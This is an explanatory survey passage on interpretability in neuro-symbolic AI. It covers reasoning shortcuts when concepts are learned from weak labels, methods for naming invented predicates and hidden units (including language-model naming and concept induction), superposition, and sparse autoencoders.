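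Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The network assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept can remove as many deterministic shortcuts as labelling everything, if each concept's images form a separate cluster. Separate clusters are plausible for handwritten digits, but less so for a concept like *obstacle*, which covers things that can look very different.

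Galván-López and colleagues combine prototypes with a search through the possible concepts. Their program stores concept combinations that fit the rules. For each training image, it selects those that give the right label and weights them by how close the image is to the prototypes, and the network learns from this weighted list. If the label is 10, for example, nine pairs of digits fit, and the pair whose prototypes are closest to the two images gets the most weight. With one labelled example per digit, the method identified 96% of digits correctly on the task with even and odd pairs, compared with 27% for an earlier search method without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%.

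Prototypes can also make it easier to check a predicate by eye. Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, point out that a logical predicate can be queried in either direction, but an ordinary neural predicate can only find the digit for an image, not an image for a digit. Their version can generate an image from the prototype for 3, so a person can see what the symbol stands for.

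If some ambiguity remains after all this, the system can at least flag it. A method called BEARS trains an ensemble of five to ten concept extractors and pushes them towards different solutions. One might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree about green lights. Their averaged prediction has low confidence for the two ambiguous concepts and high confidence for green lights.

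A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems treat the concepts in an image as independent. If it gave *pedestrian* and *red_light* a probability of 0.5 each, there would be a 0.25 probability that neither was true, and the car might not stop. BEARS averages over whole combinations of concepts, so every combination it includes still leads to "stop". The ensemble takes longer to train and doesn't correct the concepts, but Marconato and colleagues recommend using its uncertainty to decide which concepts to label. Agreement within the ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the members could have learned the same shortcut.

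Some researchers instead let the network learn concepts without constraining which ones, then name them by comparing them with labelled examples. This works if the network has learned the right concepts under the wrong names. In the driving example, it would repair only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one that simply swaps the two predicates.

### Checking the rules for symmetry

Designers can look for some shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) do this by counting the ways to assign meanings to the network's outputs without breaking the rules. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments satisfy these rules if every output has a different meaning, and seven of them are shortcuts.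 Adding the fact that the second output means 1 leaves two assignments.

The extra solutions come from symmetries in the rules, so an obvious test is to swap two meanings and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues proved that if a set of rules has no shortcuts, every such swap breaks the rules, but that this can also be true of rules with shortcuts. Suppose a system for rock, paper, scissors sees both hands and learns only from who won. Swapping any two meanings, such as rock and paper, would reverse the result whenever those two meet. But a network could read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and still get the winner of every game right.

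Takemura and colleagues' program therefore searches through all the assignments. If it finds a shortcut, a second program adds constraints until only the intended assignment is left. This takes at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts, but a constraint such as "the second output means 1" amounts to a concept label, so someone has to know what the output should mean. They also proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative assignment is enough to show that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly confirm the absence of shortcuts for every set of rules.

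Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that counts shortcuts. For the parity of three bits, it found 24 maps, including the identity, that fit the labels of all eight combinations. With only one combination in the training data, it found 192.

The first program assumes that each output of the network already responds to one kind of thing, and determines only which name belongs to it. The second assumes that each learned concept depends on a single true concept. For the car, these simplifications would leave only one shortcut, the swap, but a network that sees the whole image has 26.

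### Weak supervision or architecture?

One reply is that shortcuts come from weak supervision, meaning training on labels that only partly determine the concepts, and not from the neural-symbolic architecture. Much of the evidence supports this. The counting formula doesn't depend on how a system carries out its reasoning, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that all designs with the same rules and the same learnable maps have the same deterministic shortcuts. The plain neural networks in rsbench also didn't learn clearly better concepts, and the problem disappears with enough concept labels.

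The architecture of the concept extractor also matters, because it determines which of the maps that fit the labels the network can learn. In the experiments on parity and addition, processing the inputs separately reduced the share of models with shortcuts from at least 83% to zero, without any change to the labels.

Takemura and Inoue argue that the link between the network and the logic is also critical. Their system ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, and they report far fewer shortcuts than with older designs that use soft probabilities. But their worked example suggests another explanation. For the sum 5, its rule requires the network to recognise the first image as a 2 and the second as a 3, whereas the rule of addition would accept any two digits that add up to 5. Each sum in this task comes from only one pair of digits, so the rules effectively supply the concept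 labels. Any system that enforced these rules would reject both wrong readings.

The reply is therefore mostly right about the cause, but it doesn't show that these systems are interpretable by design. Explicit rules narrow down what the predicates can mean, in the car's case from 256 maps to 27, but seldom to one. Designers who train without concept labels to save money have to find the missing information elsewhere. Until they do, the readable names can make matters worse, because a neural-symbolic system that confused pedestrians with red lights would stop the car and give a wrong explanation, where a plain network would give none.

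## Learning predicates and rules together

If a designer supplies neither the rules nor the meanings of the predicates, the system has to learn both, and its symbols are anonymous. Suppose a system has photographs of everyone in a family, and its only labels record who is a grandparent of whom. It learns two relations of its own, *q* and *r*, and prints this rule:

*q*(x, y) ∧ *r*(y, z) → *grandparent*(x, z)

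The printed rule and its conclusions are the same under two readings of *q* and *r*. Most readers would conclude that both mean "parent". In the small family graph, the rule would then lead from Christopher to Victoria and on to her children, Colin and Charlotte. *q* could also mean "grandparent" and *r* "is the same person as", in which case the rule would lead from Christopher to Colin, and from Colin to himself.

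Many other solutions fit too. In Neural LP, the table for *q* multiplied by the table for *r* only has to give the table for *grandparent*. The labels don't include the person in the middle, y, so any two people can trade places there. If Victoria and Charlotte do, the system learns *q*(Christopher, Charlotte) and *r*(Charlotte, Colin), which connect Christopher to Colin through Colin's sister instead of his mother.

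Using one predicate twice, as in *q*(x, y) ∧ *q*(y, z), rules out "grandparent" followed by "is the same person as", but *q* could still mean something other than "parent". For example, Colin's parents are James and Victoria, and the system could swap James's parents with Victoria's. Christopher, Victoria's father, would then be recorded as James's father instead. The rule would still identify every grandparent correctly, as long as James and Victoria have all their children in common.

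### When anonymous concepts count as correct

With given rules, a system has learned the right concepts if the map α, from the true concepts to the reported ones, is the identity. That test is too strict for anonymous concepts, which have no fixed order and no names. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, replace it with a condition on α and the learned inference layer β together. A system has the intended semantics if

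α(g) = ψ(P g) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹ ψ⁻¹(c))

Here P reorders the concepts, ψ reversibly relabels each concept's values, and β\* is the true rule. The learned concepts must therefore equal the true ones up to this reordering and relabelling, and the inference layer must undo both before applying the true rule.

The car that should stop for pedestrians and red lights might learn an output A that is true when there is no red light and an output B that is true when there is a pedestrian. The order differs from the designer's, and A is negated. The car still has the intended semantics if it has also learned to stop unless A is true and B is false. Two yes-or-no concepts allow two orders and four choices of which to negate, so eight systems have the intended semantics.

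A joint reasoning shortcut is a system that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. To count the car's joint shortcuts, suppose that k of the four possible reports lead to "go". The network can then give any of those k reports for an empty road, and any of the other 4 − k for each of the three kinds of image that require a stop, so k(4 − k)³ maps fit the labels. Adding this up over all 16 possible rules gives 216 systems that fit every label. Eight of them have the intended semantics, so 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule was given. Swapping pedestrians and red lights was one of those 26, but it no longer counts as a shortcut when the rule is learned too, because the learned concepts have no fixed names.

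### Odd and even digits

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with pairs of handwritten digits, labeled by whether the sum is odd. In each training pair, the digits are both even, both odd, or odd then even.

A network can fit all these labels without recognising the digits. It outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and its inference layer subtracts the second output from the first. For 8 and 4 the result is 0 − 0 = 0, for 7 and 3 it is 1 − 1 = 0, and for 7 and 4 it is 1 − 0 = 1, all correct. For 4 and 7, a kind of pair missing from the training data, the result is 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid label. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, but neither error shows up in training because together they produce the correct labels.

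The predicates or the rule can also be wrong on their own. If the designer supplies the true rule, a network can still report every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, because this never changes whether the sum is odd. A network could also recognise all ten digits but learn the wrong rule, such as subtracting parities. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the system has to learn it.

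### A guarantee and its conditions

They also prove that some tasks rule out such errors. Like the formula for counting shortcuts, their theorem assumes that images determine the true concepts and that these determine the label. It also assumes that when two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them never gives a label more confidence than putting all of it on one of them would. Most of the systems in their experiments meet this last requirement. Under these assumptions, if the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every system that fits the training data as well as possible has the intended semantics.

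Few tasks are likely to be free of shortcuts. Adding two digits has none if the network processes each digit separately. Two 3s make 6 and two 5s make 10, so the network cannot treat 3 and 5 as the same digit and still get both sums right. If the label is only whether the sum is odd, 6 and 10 have the same label, and the network can treat 3 and 5 as the same digit without getting any label wrong.

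The experiments fit the theory. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the labels, the concepts and the rules, in that order. To score a rule, the researchers translated the true digits into the system's own symbols and fed them to the inference layer. Guessing would score about 50 on the parity rule.

| System | Sum of two digits | Whether the sum is odd |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the true rule | 98 / 99 / given | 99 / 43 / given |
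| Concept bottleneck model without concept labels | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rule as a lookup table | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |

On addition, the systems recovered both the digits and the rule from the sums alone. On parity, their labels were almost as good, but their concepts and rules were very poor. A third task used pictures of simple objects and three classes defined by a logical formula. On this task, the two systems with learned rules scored 99 for the labels, at most 22 for the concepts and 1 for the rules.

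### Remedies that stop working

Every system in these experiments already processed its digits separately, which had eliminated shortcuts in the addition task when the rule was given. On the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues also tried reconstruction, training on examples of the true rule, and a loss term for using all the concepts equally often, but none of these improved the concepts or the rules. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, made the networks use more distinct concepts, but these matched the true digits no better, and the rules did not improve. Combining the three methods that need no extra labels did not help either. BEARS, the ensemble method, reached only 30 for the concepts and 36 for the rule.

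Concept labels helped on every measure, but they were not enough when the training data left out a kind of pair. The next table shows how well a concept bottleneck model predicted labels after training without pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one.

| Extra training | Kinds of pair seen in training | Even digit before odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Examples of the true rule | 99 | 1 |
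| Labels for every digit | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

A score of 1 is far worse than guessing, as expected from a network that subtracts parities and so gets every new pair wrong. With concept labels alone, the network can recognise a 4 followed by a 7, but nothing in its training determines what output that combination should produce. Examples of the rule alone train the inference layer on true digits, which the concept extractor may never output. Even with both, the learned rule scored only 69 on the new pairs when given the true digits, and that score varied widely between runs.

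### Matching concepts with labels afterwards

To read a learned rule, a user has to find out what its concepts stand for. The usual method takes some labelled examples and measures how strongly each learned concept correlates with each true one. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose the car's two concepts give these correlations:

| | *Pedestrian* | *Red light* |
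|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Concept B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The algorithm pairs A with red lights and B with pedestrians, for a total of 1.5. Starting from the strongest match would pair A with pedestrians and leave B with red lights, for a total of 1.0.

If the system has the intended semantics, this kind of matching recovers the names exactly. If it doesn't, the algorithm still returns a pairing, even if the match is poor. In the example, A correlates almost equally with both true concepts, so it may well respond to both, and calling it "red light" would hide that.

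A network that distinguishes only odd from even digits can score very low, because it has two concepts to match with ten names. The best available names might be "3" for the odd digits and "4" for the even ones. The name "3" is then right for every 3 but wrong for 1, 5, 7 and 9, which gives an F1 score of 33, and "4" scores the same. The other eight digits score zero, so the average over all ten is 7. Two of the systems in the first table scored 7. Both also used only about two of the ten available concepts, which suggests that they had learned only whether a digit is odd or even.

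The outcome also depends on which names are available. If *q* means "grandparent" but the list of candidates contains only *parent* and *sibling*, the algorithm will choose one of those two. Matching also needs labels for the true concepts, which many designers left out of training because of their cost.

### Inventing predicates

Rule learners sometimes introduce a predicate that is not in their data. In inductive logic programming, this is known as predicate invention. An example from Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, starts with a program that knows only *mother* and *father* and has to define *grandparent*. It invents a predicate, *inv*:

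*mother*(x, y) → *inv*(x, y)

*father*(x, y) → *inv*(x, y)

*inv*(x, y) ∧ *inv*(y, z) → *grandparent*(x, z)

Without *inv*, the program would need four rules for *grandparent*, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. The name *inv* is a placeholder, but a reader can see from the definition that it holds only for mothers and fathers, so it means "parent". It cannot mean "parent-in-law" here, although that meaning would fit some of the grandparent labels equally well.

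In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues apply the same idea to images of three-dimensional scenes. Their system can invent a predicate for blue spheres, defined by two conditions: the object's colour is blue and its shape is a sphere. The researchers first train a network to detect colours and shapes, using images with labelled objects. The invented predicate is only as accurate as these detections. If the network mistook some blue cubes for spheres, the predicate would be wrong about them too, even though its definition would look correct.

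A network can also compute an invented predicate directly, leaving no definition to read. Two systems for robot planning show the difference. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) builds candidate predicates from a formal grammar, starting with the simplest, and adds those that help the planner. In one example, planning succeeds after the system adds a predicate that intuitively means the robot's hand is empty. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) instead proposes only how each action should change a new predicate, making it true or false. It then trains a neural classifier to fit that pattern and uses the classifier's errors to choose the next proposal.

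The pattern of changes in a predicate is readable, but it doesn't determine the predicate's meaning. Picking up a block makes both "the hand is empty" and "every block is resting on something" false, and putting it down makes both true again. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, note that the developers of the neural system themselves call the physical meaning of its predicates hard to interpret. Borys and Stepanova instead build complex concepts from rules over simpler predicates. Their robot learns, for example, that a tower is a block of the right material for its level, with either another tower or nothing on top. But they supply the simpler predicates and their grounding by hand, and have tested the method only on simulated blocks.

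### Asking a language model for a name

A long program full of placeholder names is tiring to read, even when the invented predicates have definitions. Gentili and colleagues tested whether large language models could supply better names. They took small, mostly hand-written sets of rules, replaced predicate names with placeholders such as *h0*, and asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to suggest names for the placeholders. Each model made three attempts and then chose among its own suggestions. Four of the models graded the results, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for one that was too general and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people graded most of the names on the same scale.

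The two best models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, correctly named all five hidden predicates in a set of family rules and 15 of 16 in a set of arithmetic rules. All seven models recognised a rule for co-authors. But for a predicate that meant "is a divisor of", three of the seven suggested some version of "is divisible by", which is the same relation in the opposite direction. The human judges caught this error, but the model judges did not. The researchers counted only one model's answer as correct. Only two models identified the hidden predicates for multiplication and division in a rule for the least common multiple. The model judges preferred the name *findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate* to *multiply*.

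The human graders were sometimes lenient too. In the family rules, four of the 14 gave full marks to *ancestor* as a name for *parent*, and another four gave it half marks.

Gentili and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples express common knowledge, which the models may have seen in training. They also hid 24 names in a real set of chemical rules. Some of the models' suggestions were close to the originals, such as *benzene_ring* for *benzene*, but the researchers could not tell without an expert whether the names were good overall. They count this test as a failure. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tasks.

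Better models would not solve the grounding problem, however. One test consisted of the grandparent rule alone, with *h0* in place of *parent* and no definition of *h0*. Six of the seven models named it *parent*. They could only have inferred this from the word *grandparent* and general knowledge of families, since the test included no pairs of people for whom *h0* holds. The name *parent* makes the rule sensible, but *h0* might actually hold for other pairs. If a model were given the rule with *q* and *r*, the text would be the same whether *q* meant "parent" or "grandparent", so the model's answer could not depend on which was true.

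When a predicate has a definition, as *inv* does, a reader can check its name against that definition. The name is then as trustworthy as the grounding of *mother* and *father*.

### Naming a predicate from its examples

The things that make a predicate true are better evidence of what it means. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sorts the objects in pictures into groups and learns rules about which groups occur together. To name a placeholder predicate in these rules, the program shows a language model a sample of the objects involved and asks how they are related, or what they have in common.

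This worked well in the simplest tasks. When pictures counted as positive if they contained a red object, the learned rule was exactly right. Another task required two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and one in different colours. The language model described the placeholders as "same shape (triangle) with different colors", with an equivalent description for circles, and the program generalised this to all shapes. The name fits the examples, but the rule ignores the pair in the same colour, so it accepts pictures that it should reject.

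The name also describes more than the network computes. A placeholder is true if the picture contains an object from each of two groups, and the network does not compare shapes or colours. A relation such as "same shape with different colors" would also apply to squares and to new colours, but the network may not treat them that way.

In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) tested the names and the rule together. Their system learns a formula by choosing among candidate parts. The network represents "and" by the smaller of two numbers, "or" by the larger, and "not" by subtracting from 1. The formula always agrees with the network's yes-or-no answers because, with these operations, rounding every number to 0 or 1 at the start gives the same answer as rounding the result at the end. For example, 0.6 "and" 0.7 gives 0.6, which rounds to true, as both inputs do. Multiplying them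 would give 0.42, which rounds to false.

This solves the problem of extracting a formula but not of interpreting it, because the formula's inputs have no known meaning. Bizzaro and Daniele tested their system on finished games of tic-tac-toe in which each square was an image of a handwritten digit, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank. The only training label was whether X had won. An image network had three output units for each square, and the meanings of these units were not set in advance.

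After training, the researchers named each unit by the digits that activated it. If its average activation was above 0.5 only for images of 0, they named it X. If it was above 0.5 for both 0 and 2, they named it "not O". They then put these names into the extracted formula and scored it on the boards themselves. A wrong name would usually lower the score, so a high score is evidence for both the names and the formula. A name from a language model does not provide this evidence by itself.

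The version of their system that learns a list of alternatives recovered the exact formula, which lists the eight ways to get three X's in a row, in four of 30 runs. The other 26 runs ended with different formulas, even though the conditions were favourable. Each square comes as a separate image, there are only three kinds of square, and labelled digits are available for naming the units.

The names also let a reader spot a wrong rule that scores well. A rival method, Concept Rule Sets, produced a formula with an F1 score of 99.1 in its best run, but all its conditions have the form "no O in this square", so it never distinguishes an X from a blank. One of its alternatives is that X has won if there is no O on a diagonal, which would make X the winner on an empty board. That rule is still correct for every finished game, because any line of three O's would cross the diagonal, and on a full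 board a diagonal without an O is all X's.

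## Matching hidden units with named concepts

Bizzaro and Daniele could name their units because each unit took a single square as input, and a square could hold only one of three things. Most hidden units have no such short list of possible meanings, and in some models a single unit has no fixed meaning.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

RESCAL, which scores a fact as aᵀRb from the two entities' lists of numbers, a and b, and the relation's table R, is such a model. Choose any invertible table S, meaning one whose effect another table, S⁻¹, can undo. Then replace every entity's list a with Sa, and every relation's table R with (S⁻¹)ᵀRS⁻¹. The score becomes

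(Sa)ᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀRS⁻¹(Sb) = aᵀRb

because each S cancels against its inverse. Every number in the model may have changed, but every fact keeps its score, so no training label can favour one version over the other.

Suppose a model of Hinton's two families gives each person two numbers, one for nationality (1 for English, −1 for Italian) and one for generation (1 for older, −1 for younger). An equivalent model stores the sum and the difference of these numbers instead.

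| Person | Nationality and generation | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Older, English | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Younger, English | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Older, Italian | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Younger, Italian | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |

The first model can score whether two people are compatriots by multiplying their first numbers, which gives 1 for Christopher and his grandson Colin. The second model adds up each person's two numbers, multiplies the totals and divides by 4. For Christopher and Colin, this is also 1 (2 × 2 / 4). But there is no English word for the first number in the second model, which is 2 for older English people, −2 for younger Italians and 0 for everyone else.

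Training often penalises large weights, which discourages stretching the coordinates but not rotating them, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries in every list and table.

Elementwise activations such as ReLU remove most of this freedom. They act on each number separately, so mixing units generally changes what the network computes. Suppose two units receive −3 and 1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. If the units received the sum and difference of these numbers instead, −2 and −4, ReLU would turn both into 0, and no later layer could recover the 1. One can still reorder the units, or multiply one of them by a positive number, if the next layer's weights compensate.

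It is therefore at least reasonable to look for meaning in the individual units of a ReLU network, but training does not specifically favor units that match concepts people have words for.

### Several concepts in one unit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) regard the structure of learned representations as the deepest obstacle to understanding what networks compute. Networks often store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

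Two units can store three concepts. Suppose a bed sets the units to (1, 0), a sink to (−0.5, 0.87) and a road to (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the products. A bed then scores 1 as a bed and −0.5 as a sink or a road, and ReLU turns the negative scores into 0. This works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together. If a picture contains both a sink and a road, each scores only 0.5. Neither unit can be named after a single concept, because the first responds to all three and the second to two of them.

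In an early trial of automatic labelling, one unit in a scene-recognition network was similarly hard to name. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) looked for words that described the images activating the unit. They found 15, including furniture such as tables and lamps, parts of a room such as the floor and the ceiling, and paintings. The unit might respond to many of these things, or to something they have in common, such as being in a furnished room. The objects appear together in photographs, so it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

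A concept can also be spread over several units. In a later experiment with the same kind of network, four of 64 units received labels that included the word "skyscraper".

### Units for pairs

Naming relations is even harder. A unit that describes one entity has one value for Victoria and another for Colin, so at best it expresses a property, such as being a mother. It cannot express *parent*, which is true or false of a pair of people. A network could have a unit for "parent of Colin", but that is also a property, and the network would need a separate unit for every child. To represent the relation itself, the network has to combine information about both people, as RESCAL does with the table R.

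Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, built PrediNet, a network that computes relations between objects in images. An ordinary image network first describes each patch of the image with a list of numbers. Each of PrediNet's 32 parallel parts, called heads, then picks out two objects by taking two weighted averages over the patches. The head computes 16 numbers for each object, using the same weights as every other head, and subtracts the second object's numbers from the first's. Each difference counts as one relation, and a difference near zero means the two objects are alike in some respect.

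The researchers tested PrediNet on small puzzles, such as deciding whether a picture contains two identical objects. They trained it on coloured shapes made of five squares, then tested it on shapes made of six squares and on striped squares. It was the only one of five networks to exceed 90% accuracy on all five puzzles with both sets of new shapes. On the puzzle about identical objects, it got every test picture right.

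Naming what the network had learned was less successful. Most heads focused on the centres of single objects, but some focused on corners or halves, or spread their attention widely. In a task about colour and shape, the outputs of some heads varied along one direction with colour and along another with shape. These are recognisable comparisons, but the researchers found them by colouring a plot of the outputs according to the correct answers.

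Shanahan and colleagues also printed the output of a small version as a logic program. This version had eight heads and eight relations, which gave 64 facts about six objects with invented names such as *ob_2*. A query for relations with a small value between *ob_2* and any other object returned four answers. But the researchers conceded that "we lack any intuitive understanding of the relations the PrediNet has discovered". The format guaranteed that every number described a relation between two objects, but not necessarily a relation that people would recognise.

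A single difference can also express only some relations. Suppose one number tracks generation, and a difference of exactly 1 means "parent". Christopher is the father of Victoria and her brother Arthur, so both must have the same number. Victoria is Colin's mother, so her number is 1 more than his. Arthur's number is then also 1 more than Colin's, which would wrongly make him Colin's parent. To express *parent*, later layers would have to combine several differences, and no single difference would represent the relation.

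### Labelling units by concept induction

Most work on naming units concerns properties, and much of it relies on a person looking at examples. Concept induction automates the search for a label. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied it to the 64 units of a layer near the output of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers.

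The researchers first ran 1,370 photographs through the network. For each unit, the positive examples were the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were those that reached at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every photograph, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. A program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that covered the positive examples and excluded the negative ones.

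Unit 1, for instance, had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples were the photographs above 8.72 and its negative examples those below 2.18. The best label was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Coverage is the share of all examples that the label classifies correctly.

High coverage is weak evidence for a label when most examples are negative. If only ten of 1,000 examples are positive, a label that matches nothing has a coverage of 0.99. One unit received the label "plank and casserole" with a coverage of 0.998, but only 3.8% of new pictures of planks and casseroles activated it, about the same share as for other pictures.

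The researchers therefore checked every label on new images by searching Google Images for the label and feeding the results to the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures activated the unit. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures (88.7%) activated unit 1.

This procedure confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 units. On held-out pictures, all of these units except "building" had significantly higher activations for their own label than for other labels. But many of the units also responded to pictures found with other labels.

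| Label | Share of its own pictures that activated the unit | Share of other pictures that did |
|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 81% | 15% |
| Mountain and bushes | 100% | 25% |
| Crosswalk | 91% | 29% |
| Skyscraper (one of two units) | 97% | 56% |
| Building | 81% | 73% |
| Central reservation | 98% | 85% |

Thirteen of the 20 units responded to more than half of the other pictures. Some of these responses may be correct, because a picture found by searching for "crosswalk" usually also shows a road, and "road" is another unit's label. Even so, such a unit's name is weak evidence of what activated it. If one picture in 20 shows a crosswalk and the others activate unit 1 as often as in the test, only about one in seven of the pictures that activate it would show a crosswalk.

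The percentages probably count any activation above zero. The 2023 paper describes the threshold as 80% of the unit's maximum, but its averages rule that out. If 91% of the crosswalk pictures had reached 8.72, their average would be at least 7.98, and the paper gives 4.17. A 2024 follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, reports the same percentages without that threshold. How strongly a unit activates is therefore more informative than whether it activates. For example, the unit for central reservations responds to nearly everything, but about twice as strongly to pictures of central reservations.

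The follow-up compared concept induction, which gave confirmed labels for 20 units, with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect, which matches images with common English words, gave confirmed labels for eight units. The language model GPT-4, which was given the lists of objects in the positive and negative examples, produced confirmed labels for 27 units. GPT-4's labels were more repetitive, with 14 different labels across its 27 units, compared with 19 across the 20 units for concept induction.

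The same study also trained a simple classifier to detect each proposed concept from all 64 units together. Average accuracy was 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction. Since the labels of only 20 single units were confirmed, much of the information about these concepts is probably spread over the layer. Such a classifier shows that the information is present, but it does not explain how the network uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí point out about probes of this kind.

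The largest of these studies, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026), examined networks that classify crops, weeds and flowers. Such networks can often classify a picture from the background alone, so the researchers investigated what the units respond to in small patches of background. They described each patch by measurements of features such as edges and texture, so a label was a range of values instead of an object.

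They began with 105,000 combinations of a unit and a type of measurement. Of these, 48,013 produced a label that they could test on new patches, and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested. A label passed if the patches it matched had significantly higher activations, by a large enough margin that a matching patch would have the higher activation in about two out of three comparisons with another patch.

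The pass rate averaged 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep ones. Part of this difference arises because the researchers tested the two most successful kinds of measurement, edges and a texture measure called Gabor filters, only in the middle layers. But the pass rate for Tamura texture, which they tested at every depth, also fell from 55% to 34%. Deep units may respond to features more abstract than texture, which none of these labels describe.

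A high pass rate did not mean that a network relied heavily on the background. The rate was highest for sugarcane, where the earlier evidence of this reliance was moderate, and lowest for cassava, where that evidence was strong. The researchers did not test whether changing the measured features would change the classification, so a validated label may describe something that the network detects but hardly uses.

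### What a correct name requires

A label can pass all these checks and still mislead, because photographs with crosswalks also contain roads, kerbs and traffic lights. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a stricter definition. In their terms, a network's representation is aligned with a person's concepts if the value of each unit that is supposed to be interpretable has the form

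Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the unit's value, G is the one concept that it tracks and Nⱼ is random noise. The definition has two conditions:

- If G stays fixed, forcibly changing any other concept leaves Mⱼ unchanged.
- As G increases, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

Every concept the person wants to recognise must also have at least one unit that tracks it. Several units may track the same concept, as when two units both track skyscrapers.

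The aim is for a person to be able to transfer their own concept names to the hidden units. A picture can be thought of as having one knob for each concept. If turning up the crosswalk knob steadily raises one unit's value, and no other knob changes that value, the person can safely call the unit "crosswalk".

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers often link with interpretability, but it isn't sufficient. A unit might depend only on generation but have a value of 0.2 for grandparents, 0.9 for parents and 0.5 for children. Someone watching the unit would struggle to see that it tracks generation. Hinton's generation unit was easier to recognise because its value for the middle generation fell between its values for the other two.

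Internet searches can't establish alignment because they don't vary one feature at a time. A proper test of unit 1 would require pairs of pictures that are identical except for the crosswalk. The responses to other roads suggest that unit 1 would fail this test.

Training on labelled concepts does not guarantee alignment either. In one example that Marconato and colleagues discuss, a network learns the shape and size of a figure from complete labels, with the figure always in the centre. The researchers then move the figure towards one of two corners. Using only the units for shape and size, a second model can predict which corner the figure is near with better than chance accuracy. Some information about position has therefore leaked into units that are meant to represent only shape and size.

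Under this definition, whether a representation is aligned depends on the person. "Intraepithelial" may be a useful name for a doctor and meaningless to the patient, so the same representation can be aligned for the doctor but not for the patient. In systems that learn their own rules, the test for anonymous concepts instead compares them with the true concepts behind the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

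If a network stores concepts as mixtures of units, it makes sense to search for the mixtures. Sparse autoencoders are now a standard tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network, trained on the activations x of one layer. It turns them into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x:

f = ReLU(Wx + c) and x̂ = Vf + d

Training adjusts W, V, c and d to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the features, while keeping the columns of V at a fixed length. Each column of V is a direction in the layer, and its feature measures how strongly that direction is present.

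In the example with two units and three concepts, an autoencoder with three features could separate the bed, the sink and the road. The penalty favours this solution, since describing a sink by its own direction gives a penalty of 1, while building it from movements along the two original units gives 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The penalty therefore selects particular directions even where the network has no preferred coordinates. This is useful for transformers, the networks behind language models, because their layers exchange information through a shared list of numbers that they read and write by linear operations.

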